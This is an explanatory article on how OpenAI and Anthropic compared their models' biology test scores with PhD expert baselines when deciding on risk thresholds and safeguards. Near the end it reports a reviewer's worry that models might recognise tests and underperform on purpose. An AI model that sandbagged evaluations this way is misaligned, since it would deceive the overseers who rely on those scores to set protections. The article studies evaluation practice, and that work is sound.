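# How OpenAI and Anthropic used expert baselines in deciding whether their models had crossed biology risk thresholds

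## What is an expert baseline, and which biology thresholds is it used to test?

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists achieve on a test, which an AI developer compares with its model's score on the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both report such comparisons for biology. The specialists usually hold PhDs, and many of the questions concern laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed or what an experienced scientist would change. The companies make these comparisons because a model that can help an honest researcher with such problems might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

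The comparisons appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report safety tests and risk decisions. Biology is only part of each card. OpenAI's card for o1, a December 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, also covers invented facts, social bias and users' attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than 120 pages and includes an assessment of Opus 4's possible welfare. Even a card of that length is a summary, and the company that writes it decides what to include.

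Each card relies on a policy in which the company had set out the capabilities that would require stronger protection. Neither company defined its biology threshold by how well experts score, so a baseline is evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the threshold is.

### OpenAI's levels, before and after April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy in force for o1, graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model was rated Low for CBRN if its information was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and Medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.

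OpenAI rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it helped so much that anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology, could create a threat. Critical was for more severe cases, including a model that could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a human. OpenAI described the boundaries between the levels as speculative, but it attached firm rules to them. It would release only models that rated Medium or below with their safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that rated High or below.

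o1 came out as Medium. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that the model could help experts with planning how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI thought the added risk limited, since such experts know a great deal already. It also judged that o1 did not enable non-experts to create threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill which a model cannot replace. The staff who ran the tests used "indicators", which mapped results to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the evidence, then settled the level. Where a result met an indicator or came close to one, the group was to look further before deciding, so a score did not fix the rating by itself.

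OpenAI replaced this scheme with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, one day before it published the card for its next major reasoning model, o3. The new framework governed both o3 and ChatGPT Agent, a later system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels but dropped Low and Medium, which it said had played no operational part in its work. In biology and chemistry, a model now has High capability if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices, by which OpenAI means people with some basic technical training in a relevant field, produce a threat that is already known.

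"Counterfactual" here means help that the novice would otherwise have lacked, and OpenAI set the baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, so the company cannot excuse a new model by arguing that a novice could get the same help from last year's chatbot. The 2025 revision also narrowed the High level in one respect. Helping an expert develop a novel threat was enough for High in 2023, but the revision lists such help only under Critical, and only if the new threat would be highly dangerous.

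Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, it must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also protect the model against theft. A model with Critical capability needs the safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model within its framework's scope. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has reached the capability level, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or a study in a working laboratory. The group's conclusion is a recommendation. The chief executive,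 or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board may review that decision, and the full board may reverse it.

The framework gives no figure for any biology test, so people outside the company cannot tell from it whether, for example, matching the typical PhD scientist on a set of questions counts as reaching an indicative threshold. The definition of High is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes the wording for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The criticism is fair, and it matters for baselines because no test score can correspond exactly to the threshold if the company has not settled how many novices must succeed.

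### Anthropic's threshold and the burden of proof

Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in which the threshold covering biology is called CBRN-3. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. An appendix specifies that Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic admits in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

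The policy states the threshold differently in two places. In the main table, the help must extend to both creating or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it. In the appendix, help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one is enough, which, read literally, is much easier to meet. Anthropic says that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and that it keeps a list of capabilities that would lead it to act. It considers the list sensitive and shares it only with selected organisations.

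CBRN-4, the next threshold above CBRN-3, concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic provisionally defines it as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme, whereas CBRN-3 concerns help to beginners.

A model that reaches CBRN-3 requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, whereas earlier Claude models needed only those of ASL-2. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard requires protections against misuse that withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The security standard requires protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without any protections. This standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorist groups and most others, but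 not by state programmes that single out Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards applied to Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for what those models missed, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report ways around the blocking. Legitimate organisations can apply for exemptions. For security, two people must authorise certain kinds of access, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying out something as large as a model's weights would take long enough to be noticed.

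The rule for when these safeguards apply differs from OpenAI's in an important way. Anthropic has to make a positive case that a model is far enough *below* the threshold. The case has four parts:

1. Anthropic must identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model.
2. Its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
3. Its researchers must have tried, with the means a realistic attacker would have, to draw those skills out.
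4. It must forecast informally whether further training or better technique would change the results before the next full round of testing.

If the company cannot make the case, it will act "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In announcing the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic said more simply that the higher protections are required if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. They must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before release.

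Under this rule, a model can receive ASL-3 safeguards even though nobody has shown it to be dangerous, as Opus 4 did. OpenAI's framework is also cautious, committing the company to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But its advisory group can conclude that a model lacks High capability simply because its automated test results stayed below the indicative thresholds. So when a model matches specialists, OpenAI has a reason to suspect that it has reached High, while Anthropic loses one of its arguments for staying at ASL-2.

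Anthropic rewrote its entire policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and by July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4.

### Thresholds about novices, tests against specialists

OpenAI's High capability threshold and Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold both concern how much further a person with some technical schooling but no specialist training gets with the model than without it. An expert baseline compares a model working alone on written questions with people who already have the skills, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model helps a less skilled person.

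Using a model's score against experts to judge how much it would help a novice requires several further assumptions. The questions have to resemble the obstacles a novice would meet, the novice has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, and written advice has to carry over into hands-on lab work. The comparison can understate the help a model gives, because one that scores below the typical specialist may still know far more than a beginner and help them a good deal. It can also overstate that help, because a beginner may still get stuck in the lab even with a model that outscores specialists on written tests.

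Developers seem to use baselines mostly because they are practical. Specialists sit the test once, and the developer can then compare every later model with their score with little extra work, including unfinished versions during training. In explaining its 2025 revision, OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason to favour tests that scale, with occasional slower studies to check them. A baseline also makes a raw score easier to interpret. Readers learn very little from a model's score of 50% unless they know whether PhD scientists scored 40% or 90% on the same questions.

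### Median, 80th percentile and consensus

Experts score differently on the same test, so "the expert score" can refer to several figures. In the o1 system card, OpenAI compared models with a median and a consensus expert score. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) also used an 80th percentile.

The median baseline is the middle expert's score when the experts are ranked by score. About four fifths of the experts score at or below the 80th percentile baseline. Both baselines describe experts working alone. The consensus baseline is the score of the experts' pooled answers.

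Suppose that five experts take a test of ten questions and get 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 of them right. The middle score is 6, so the median baseline is 60%. The 80th percentile falls a fifth of the way from the fourth score to the fifth, at 6.2, or about 62%. (Other textbook methods would put it anywhere between 60% and 68%; with a panel this small the choice of method moves the bar.)

The consensus answer to each question is the one that a majority of the five experts choose. The experts gave 28 correct answers in total, which could mean that exactly three of them were right on each of eight questions and only two were right on each of the other two. The majority would then be right on eight of the ten questions, so the group would score 80%, although no expert scored above 70%.

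Pooling works here because the experts get different questions wrong, so each expert's mistakes are outvoted by the others. If the weaker experts knew only things that the stronger ones also knew, the same five people would score only 60% by vote, the same as the median expert.

Now let a model take the test and get 7 out of 10.

| Bar | How to find it | Value | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28 correct answers out of 50 | 56% | above |
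| Median | third of the five scores in order | 60% | above |
| 80th percentile | a fifth of the way from the fourth score to the fifth | about 62% | above |
| Best individual | the highest score | 70% | level |
| Consensus | majority vote on each question | 80% | below |

This model outperforms the median expert but falls short of the expert consensus, so a claim about how it compares with experts is unclear without the name of the baseline used. The right baseline depends on the question. The median represents consulting one ordinary specialist, and the consensus represents having a panel of them on call. A novice plotting an attack would normally have neither, so it is hard to see why the higher baseline should be the one that matters for High capability or CBRN-3.

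The consensus figure also depends on how the developer combines the experts' answers, and OpenAI does not state its method in the biology sections of the system cards for o1, o3 and ChatGPT Agent. For multiple-choice questions, the obvious method is a vote. For free-text answers, someone must decide which answers are equivalent before counting them, or the developer might instead let the experts confer. These methods could produce quite different baselines from the same experts.

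The models' scores are also uncertain. OpenAI reported them with 95% confidence intervals, which it calculated by resampling the models' repeated attempts at each question. It warned that this method can understate the uncertainty on a small test because it does not capture all the variation in difficulty between questions. The intervals also do not account for which experts happened to take the test, so a score two or three points above the median of a small panel does not clearly show that a model outperforms experts.

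### Three other ways of bringing in experts

System cards also contain other kinds of evidence that involve experts and are easily mistaken for baselines. The o1 card includes two of these kinds.

In a head-to-head comparison, a judge sees a model's answer and an expert's answer to the same question and picks the better one. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare long written answers on accuracy, ease of understanding and ease of carrying them out in a laboratory. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its answer, so at 50% they prefer the model as often as the expert. Because the win rate measures only relative quality, a model can win most comparisons with poor answers or lose most with good ones.

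A lab can also ask experts for their opinion of a model. For the o1 card, six biology experts worked with the model over a week while they answered long questions on biological risk. All six reported that it sped up their searching, and two said it helped significantly by supplying information they would not have found online. In another exercise, specialists from the firm Signature Science tried 34 scenarios and rated the risk of 22 as Medium and 12 as Low. Such judgements can capture things that a fixed set of questions misses, such as how a model behaves over a long conversation, but they are impressions not backed by test scores.

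In an uplift trial, experimenters give the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one with only the internet or other permitted resources, and score what each group produces. The difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. This design matches the wording of both thresholds most closely, provided the participants are novices. In 2023, OpenAI published a mock scorecard to show how it might justify a CBRN rating. Every biology example in it was an uplift trial comparing people who had a search engine and a GPT model with people who had only a search engine. One version used professionals with doctorates and another used undergraduates. The scorecard also included a comparison with a human baseline, but under cybersecurity.

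It can be hard to tell from a published report whether a test measured uplift or collected opinions. The o1 card's list of tests describes the exercise with the six biologists as a measure of how well experts perform with and without the model, but the results it reports are the experts' own accounts of how useful the model was. Because the card gives no scores for the two conditions, readers can tell that the experts found o1 useful but not how much it improved their answers.

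Uplift trials need new participants for each model and take far longer than an automated test. The task also has to be a harmless stand-in, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. But it takes less inference to get from the results to a conclusion about the threshold.

### Helpful-only models and lower bounds

Developers often run these tests on a different version of the model from the one they release. A released model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a biorisk question earns no marks, so its score would reflect how often it refuses as well as what it knows. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only model, an internal version without refusal training that answers even when the answer is unsafe. The o1 card uses the related term "pre-mitigation" for research models that lack the released version's additional safety training.

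The release and helpful-only versions of a model can perform very differently. In the o3 card, OpenAI noted that on one set of long biorisk questions, the versions meant for release refused every step of operational planning, while the helpful-only versions could put together relevant information across all the stages tested. Readers need to check which version a score belongs to, because a low score from a released model may show that its refusals work but doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

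In its policy, Anthropic tells its testers to assume that attackers may find prompts that defeat a model's safety training, or may steal its weights. The company therefore tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. It tested several of these for each Claude 4 model, taken from different points in training, alongside versions with safety training and the final candidates. Some versions did better on weapons questions and others on hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), to be cautious, the company included the scores from all of them in the report for its decision-makers, although most of its published results are from the final model.

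Both OpenAI cards describe the results as lower bounds on what a model may later do in the world, even with refusals removed, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Better prompting, further training on the subject, more working time or better "scaffolding" (software that gives a model tools and organises its work in steps) might produce stronger results, and many of these improvements arrive after release. Anthropic similarly requires a forecast of future test results.

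If a model beats the median expert baseline, finding better ways to draw out its abilities later will not undo that result. But if it misses by a few points, the developer knows only that its own staff had not gotten the model to beat the baseline by the date of the test.

A score can also overstate what a model can do, in which case it is not a lower bound. The most common cause is contamination, which means that the model saw the answers during training or can look them up. OpenAI raised the problem because o3 and o4-mini can search the web, so they might find a published solution and score well without the reasoning the test was meant to measure. A model may then pass an expert baseline on questions it could not have answered by itself.

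## How well did OpenAI's models troubleshoot laboratory protocols compared with PhD scientists?

Troubleshooting a laboratory experiment means working out why it failed and what to change. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's biology tests concentrate on this skill because the company suspects that learning laboratory work, and troubleshooting in particular, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI gave o1 four troubleshooting tests for which expert scores exist. One also covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. The other three gave conflicting results. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended and BioLP-Bench, which ask about errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's models generally scored below scientists, but on a set of virology questions even a model older than o1 scored above the human average.

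### ProtocolQA Open-Ended

ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. It is part of a larger collection, LAB-Bench, which Anthropic has used to test Claude. Each question presents a common published protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, with a serious error added. It then describes the laboratory result of following the faulty version and asks how to fix the protocol.

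OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of these questions, so the model had to write its own short answers. OpenAI considered this version, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, harder and more realistic. For comparison, it recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience (hands-on work with materials such as cells and chemicals).

The median scientist scored 42%, and OpenAI put the consensus baseline at 57% in the o1 card. Every model it tested scored below both figures. o1 scored 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, and about the same as o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI published the exact scores only in a chart.

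The pre-mitigation version of o1 beat GPT-4o by only 6 points, two fewer than the post-mitigation version, although a model without refusal training should do at least as well as one that sometimes refuses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes this pattern and suggests that the training used to make a model "helpful-only" may damage its performance. The two-point difference could also be chance. But if the training is the cause, a helpful-only score is not always the highest a model can reach, and developers should test both versions.

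In the o3 system card of April 2025, the consensus baseline had changed to 54%. OpenAI did not explain the change, and it still described 19 scientists and 108 questions. All versions of o3 and o4-mini scored below 54%, and all except the helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing, which scored 43%, were also below the median of 42%. OpenAI warned that the test might be contaminated. FutureHouse had published the original questions, so online discussion of them could have helped a model even if it could not look up the answers directly.

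OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported a lower score for the same version of o3. OpenAI attributed the drop to "further decontamination efforts", which it did not describe. The helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent with browsing now scored highest of the models compared, but it was also below 42%.

After the correction, none of the models in these cards had beaten the median scientist. The baseline does not appear to have settled OpenAI's risk decisions. In April, OpenAI judged o3 to be below High capability while reporting that one version of it had passed the median. In July, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability, although that model had not passed the median.

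### What 108 questions can show

The median of 42% corresponds to about 45 correct answers and o3's 43% to about 46, so o3 could have scored above the median just by finding one or two answers online.

The lead would have meant little even without contamination. OpenAI wants to know how well a model troubleshoots in general, and the 108 questions are only a sample of possible problems. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 4.8 percentage points when *p* = 0.43 and *n* = 108. This gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so a model that scored 43% on these questions might score anywhere from 34% to 52% on a much larger set of the same kind. OpenAI's published confidence intervals do not capture all of this uncertainty.

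The experts' median is also uncertain, because another 19 scientists would have produced a different one. OpenAI has not published the individual scores, but its 2026 cards describe 54% as the 80th percentile of expert performance. If that is right and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the 12-point gap between the median and the 80th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. The median of 19 such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a second panel could easily have had a median of 36% or 48%.

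Some of this uncertainty cancels out because the model and the experts answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. But a small lead could still come from the choice of questions. If a model and a typical expert differed on only a fifth of the questions, with one right and the other wrong, the choice of questions alone would give the gap between their scores a margin of error of about 8 points.

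A model that scores within a few points of 42% is best described as roughly level with the median scientist in this panel. The score reported for o3 was above 42% in April and below it in July, but a difference of a question or two is too small to show that the model was better or worse than the median scientist. The gap to 54% is harder to attribute to chance, though the uncertainty about the experts applies there too.

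### BioLP-Bench and the virology questions

For o1, OpenAI also used BioLP-Bench, a published test in which the model gives short answers about errors in laboratory protocols. The published baseline was an average expert score of 38.4%. o1-preview scored 36% and the two versions of o1 scored 33–34%, which OpenAI described as slightly below the experts. All three models scored well above GPT-4o, which scored about 20% by OpenAI's figures.

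On BioLP-Bench, as on ProtocolQA, the o1 family scored slightly below experts. This doesn't strongly confirm the ProtocolQA result, because the two tests have similar formats and OpenAI didn't report how many questions or experts it used for BioLP-Bench. Without those numbers, readers can't work out whether a gap of 2 to 5 points is meaningful. The expert baseline is also an average instead of a median, so a few very good or very bad experts could have moved it. OpenAI did not list BioLP-Bench among its biology evaluations for o3.

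The 350 virology questions, some with images, were about troubleshooting experiments and came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. For all three cards, OpenAI used a version in which the model had to choose a single answer. o1 scored 59%, and OpenAI's commentary in the o1 card compared this only with GPT-4o's score, which was 18 points lower. Four months later, in the o3 card, OpenAI gave an average human baseline of 40% and reported that every model it had tested, including GPT-4o, scored higher.

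The baseline was of little use for deciding whether o3 or ChatGPT Agent had become dangerous, because GPT-4o had already passed it. GPT-4o scored about 41% on the o1 card's figures, a lead small enough to be chance, since the margin of error on 350 questions is about 5 points. o1's lead of 19 points is too large to be chance. ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models, so OpenAI saw no improvement on this test in the model that it went on to treat as High.

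SecureBio also manually tested ChatGPT Agent on 25 of its own virology questions. Ten were controls that o3 reliably answered, and 15 were hard questions that o3 got right in at most three of ten attempts. For each question, at least one human expert had answered correctly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Agent answered the controls and failed the hard questions, much as o3 did. A model could evidently outperform the average virologist and still miss problems that some virologists could solve.

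### How the answer format moves the bar

SecureBio's questions also have a harder version, and ProtocolQA has an easier one. Comparing the two versions of each test shows how much a model's performance relative to experts can depend on the answer format.

| Test | Form | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | multiple choice | about 79% | o1-preview 81% |
| ProtocolQA | open-ended | median 42% | o1-preview below 42% |
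| SecureBio virology | single answer | average 40% | o1 59% |
| SecureBio virology | select all that apply | average 22.1% | o1 35%, o3 43.8% |

On the original multiple-choice ProtocolQA, o1-preview matched experts who could use the internet. When OpenAI removed the answer options, both scores fell by about half, the model's more than the experts'. A company that published only the multiple-choice result could therefore have reported that its model matched experts at troubleshooting.

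The open-ended result is preferable partly because a scientist with a failed experiment has no short list of candidate errors to choose from. McCaslin and colleagues add that multiple-choice options can contain accidental clues to the right answer, and that scores on multiple-choice tests may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended ones. But some of the drop from 79% to 42% may be due to different people or different working conditions, because OpenAI collected new expert scores for the open-ended version and did not say whether those 19 scientists could use the internet.

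The harder form of the virology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Virologists with PhDs, or working towards them, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. To get the question right, the person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024.

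SecureBio recruited 36 virologists for the baseline. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access and questions in their own sub-areas. o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions matched to each one's specialty, although it had struggled to reach the median on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

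The strict marking makes gaps in accuracy look larger than they are. Suppose a question has seven statements, which is in the middle of the range, and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷), close to the experts' actual average. Raising accuracy on each statement to about 89% would raise the score to 44%. o3 scored about twice as high as the experts, but under these simplified assumptions it was only about nine percentage points more accurate on each statement. That is still a considerable advantage, since it means o3 made a little over half as many mistakes.

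Changing the answer format reversed the order of models and experts on ProtocolQA, but not on the virology test. o1 scored 59% on the single-answer form, and *Biological weapons development*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site TakeOverBench, lists it at 35% on VCT. Each score is roughly one and a half times the expert average for that form. The answer format therefore cannot fully explain why models did well in virology and less well on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Models may be better at choosing among written statements, even when the choice is hard, than at finding an error unprompted. Or virologists may leave a written record that models can learn from more easily than they can learn general bench skills. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

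### What OpenAI disclosed about its 19 scientists

To address this kind of problem, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies and produced STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should report about each test. They cite OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA as an example of a company changing a published benchmark. They say such changes can improve a test, but that outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation.

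Three items on the checklist concern human baselines: who the participants were, how they scored and what conditions they worked under. Each item has a minimum requirement and a fuller one for complete credit. The table below applies them to OpenAI's accounts of ProtocolQA Open-Ended in its system cards.

| STREAM asks for | Level | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | minimum | 19 |
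| Qualifications and field | minimum | PhD and over a year in a wet lab; no fields given |
| Method of recruitment | full credit | missing |
| Summary of human scores | minimum | median, plus a higher figure of 57% and later 54% |
| Uncertainty in those scores, and reasons for the statistic chosen | full credit | missing |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | full credit, if there were any | none mentioned |
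| Time allowed and resources available | minimum | missing |
| Incentives and time actually spent | full credit | missing |

OpenAI thus meets the minimum for reporting scores, comes close to it for describing the participants, and doesn't meet it for working conditions. It doesn't give the participants' fields, which matters because a "PhD scientist" could be someone who runs the relevant procedures every week or a specialist in a very different field with just over a year of bench experience. It's also unclear whether all 19 answered all 108 questions. If each answered only some of them, the median would be less certain than estimated above.

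The working conditions matter most for interpreting a score of 42%. If the scientists had a minute or two per question and nothing to consult, the baseline understates their ability, and a model that equals it may be much less capable than a working scientist. If they had hours, internet access and a bonus for good answers, a model that nearly equals them is impressive. McCaslin and colleagues warn about the first possibility in particular, because a rushed or poorly motivated panel produces too low a baseline and makes models look more dangerous than they are.

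OpenAI could fill most of these gaps in a paragraph, and none of the missing details would help anyone build a weapon. The VCT baseline is better documented. Together, OpenAI's later cards and the post about VCT report how many virologists took part, that they could use the internet, that they answered questions in their own specialties, and how well the stronger ones did.

### Scores in 2026

OpenAI still used both tests in 2026, but it adopted the select-all form of the virology test, which it described as SecureBio's preferred setting. It also published an indicative threshold for each test, which earlier cards had not included with the results. The virology threshold is 31%, which OpenAI estimated as the 80th percentile of expert scores by rounding up the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile.

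The threshold for ProtocolQA Open-Ended is 54%. OpenAI now calls this figure the 80th percentile of expert performance, but called it the consensus in the o3 and ChatGPT Agent cards.

| Card | Date | Human scores | Highest model score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | median 42%, consensus 57% | below 42% |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | median 42%, consensus 54% | 43%, later lowered |
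| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | median 42%, consensus 54% | below 42% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80th percentile 54% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80th percentile 54% | 41.4%, or 45.4% adjusted for refusals |

OpenAI did not explain the new label where it reported the results. Both statistics could be 54%, but it is at least as likely that one of the labels is wrong. If 54% was always the 80th percentile, then the 2025 models had failed to match the best fifth of individual scientists, and the cards had wrongly described this as falling short of the whole panel's pooled answers.

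OpenAI also no longer compares its models with the median scientist. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 43.5%, above the 42% that OpenAI had reported for the median scientist. Given the margins of error, this lead means no more than o3's did. But in the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI noted only that the model scored below 54%, so someone who reads only that card would not learn that the model had performed about as well as the typical expert.

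The models scored far above the threshold on the virology test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor, that the model scored 55.8% on a slightly smaller set of 322 questions. Astra refused some questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 63.1%, which the company treats as an upper bound on what the model could do.

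SecureBio's own tests give similar results. In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off, and found that it exceeded all the expert human scores on SecureBio's question-based tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the next model, which SecureBio examined both by hand and with benchmarks. That model's best VCT score was 53.5%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had seen, and 57.7% on a second version of the test. SecureBio excludes questions that a model refuses instead of counting them as correct, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's adjusted ones.

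The newest models have not clearly moved further ahead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's November card, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that results on the tests for High capability had "regressed slightly". He worried that the models might recognise tests and underperform on purpose, though he said this was more a general concern than one about these scores.

Models' scores rose from 43.8% to about 56% on VCT but stayed in the low forties on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Of OpenAI's four tests for High biological capability, ProtocolQA Open-Ended was the only one on which GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold. It met the threshold on the other three, including TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols. Refusals explain little of Astra's low score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, since counting them all as correct adds only 4 points. The scores also aren't strictly comparable over time,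 because o3's 43% came from a helpful-only version, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra that it had trained to refuse some requests.

Another possible explanation is that the test has a low ceiling. Removing the answer options may have left some questions with several reasonable fixes, of which the answer key accepts only one. McCaslin and colleagues caution that rigid marking can lower the scores of highly capable models, and they cite earlier work in which scores on some biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100% because of errors in the questions or answers. The experts' median of 42% is consistent with this explanation, since the same marking would have lowered their scores too. OpenAI could check by asking independent scientists to judge the answers it marked wrong. Without such a check, a score below 54% is weak evidence that a model troubleshoots worse than a strong PhD scientist.

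## Did OpenAI's models match experts on tacit laboratory knowledge?

OpenAI's remaining troubleshooting test for o1 also covers tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up in the lab or from one another. Published methods seldom include everything that made them work, so a researcher who can't reproduce one will usually ask somebody who has. A person planning an attack in secret has few people to ask, and could fail even with every relevant paper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tacit knowledge and troubleshooting as main obstacles for novices. A model that could stand in for an experienced colleague would lower that barrier.

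### The questions written with Gryphon Scientific

OpenAI built its test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering the five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. OpenAI intended the tacit knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field. To find the answers, an outsider would have to know people who work in it or track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers. The other questions concern troubleshooting, and only someone who has tried the protocol is supposed to know the answer.

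Neither OpenAI nor Gryphon has published the questions, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training and cannot look them up. OpenAI therefore calls the set uncontaminated, a claim it could not make about ProtocolQA.

The system cards for o1, o3 and ChatGPT Agent give expert scores for this test without describing the experts. An OpenAI paper from August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), describes them as people with a PhD in a field such as virology, genetics or microbiology and at least a year of wet-lab experience. For this test, the paper defines the consensus answer to a question as the option that the largest number of experts chose. It does not give the number of experts or the conditions under which they worked.

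| Card | Date | Expert scores | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | none | 69%, by majority of ten attempts |
| o1 | December 2024 | median 57%, consensus 80% | all above the median, none above the consensus |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | all but o3-mini above the 80th percentile, none above the consensus |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | all above the 80th percentile, none above the consensus |

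The first score, 69%, comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which labels it "consensus@10". The model attempted each question ten times and OpenAI graded its most common answer, so "consensus" means agreement among the model's own answers, not with experts. Without an expert score for comparison, readers could not tell whether 69% was good. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. By the expert baselines OpenAI published later, 69% was 12 points above the median expert and 6 points above the 80th percentile.

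That comparison is rough. GPT-4o might have scored lower on single attempts, because voting removes occasional slips, although Wallace and colleagues found that voting did not help a version of gpt-oss, a later OpenAI model, on this test. The question set may also have changed. No whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 69% (41 would be 68%, and 42 would be 70%), though OpenAI could have got that score by averaging several rounds of voting.

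The o1 card offers firmer evidence. In it, OpenAI reported that every model it compared, including GPT-4o, beat the median expert, and that the o1 models did clearly better than GPT-4o. So GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, had already outscored the median expert on questions designed to be obscure to outsiders.

### From the median to the 80th percentile

In the o3 card, OpenAI replaced the median for this test with the 80th percentile. It gave no reason in the biology section, and it kept the median for ProtocolQA Open-Ended in the same card. A sensible reason would have been that every model in the o1 comparison had passed the median, so the median no longer distinguished between them.

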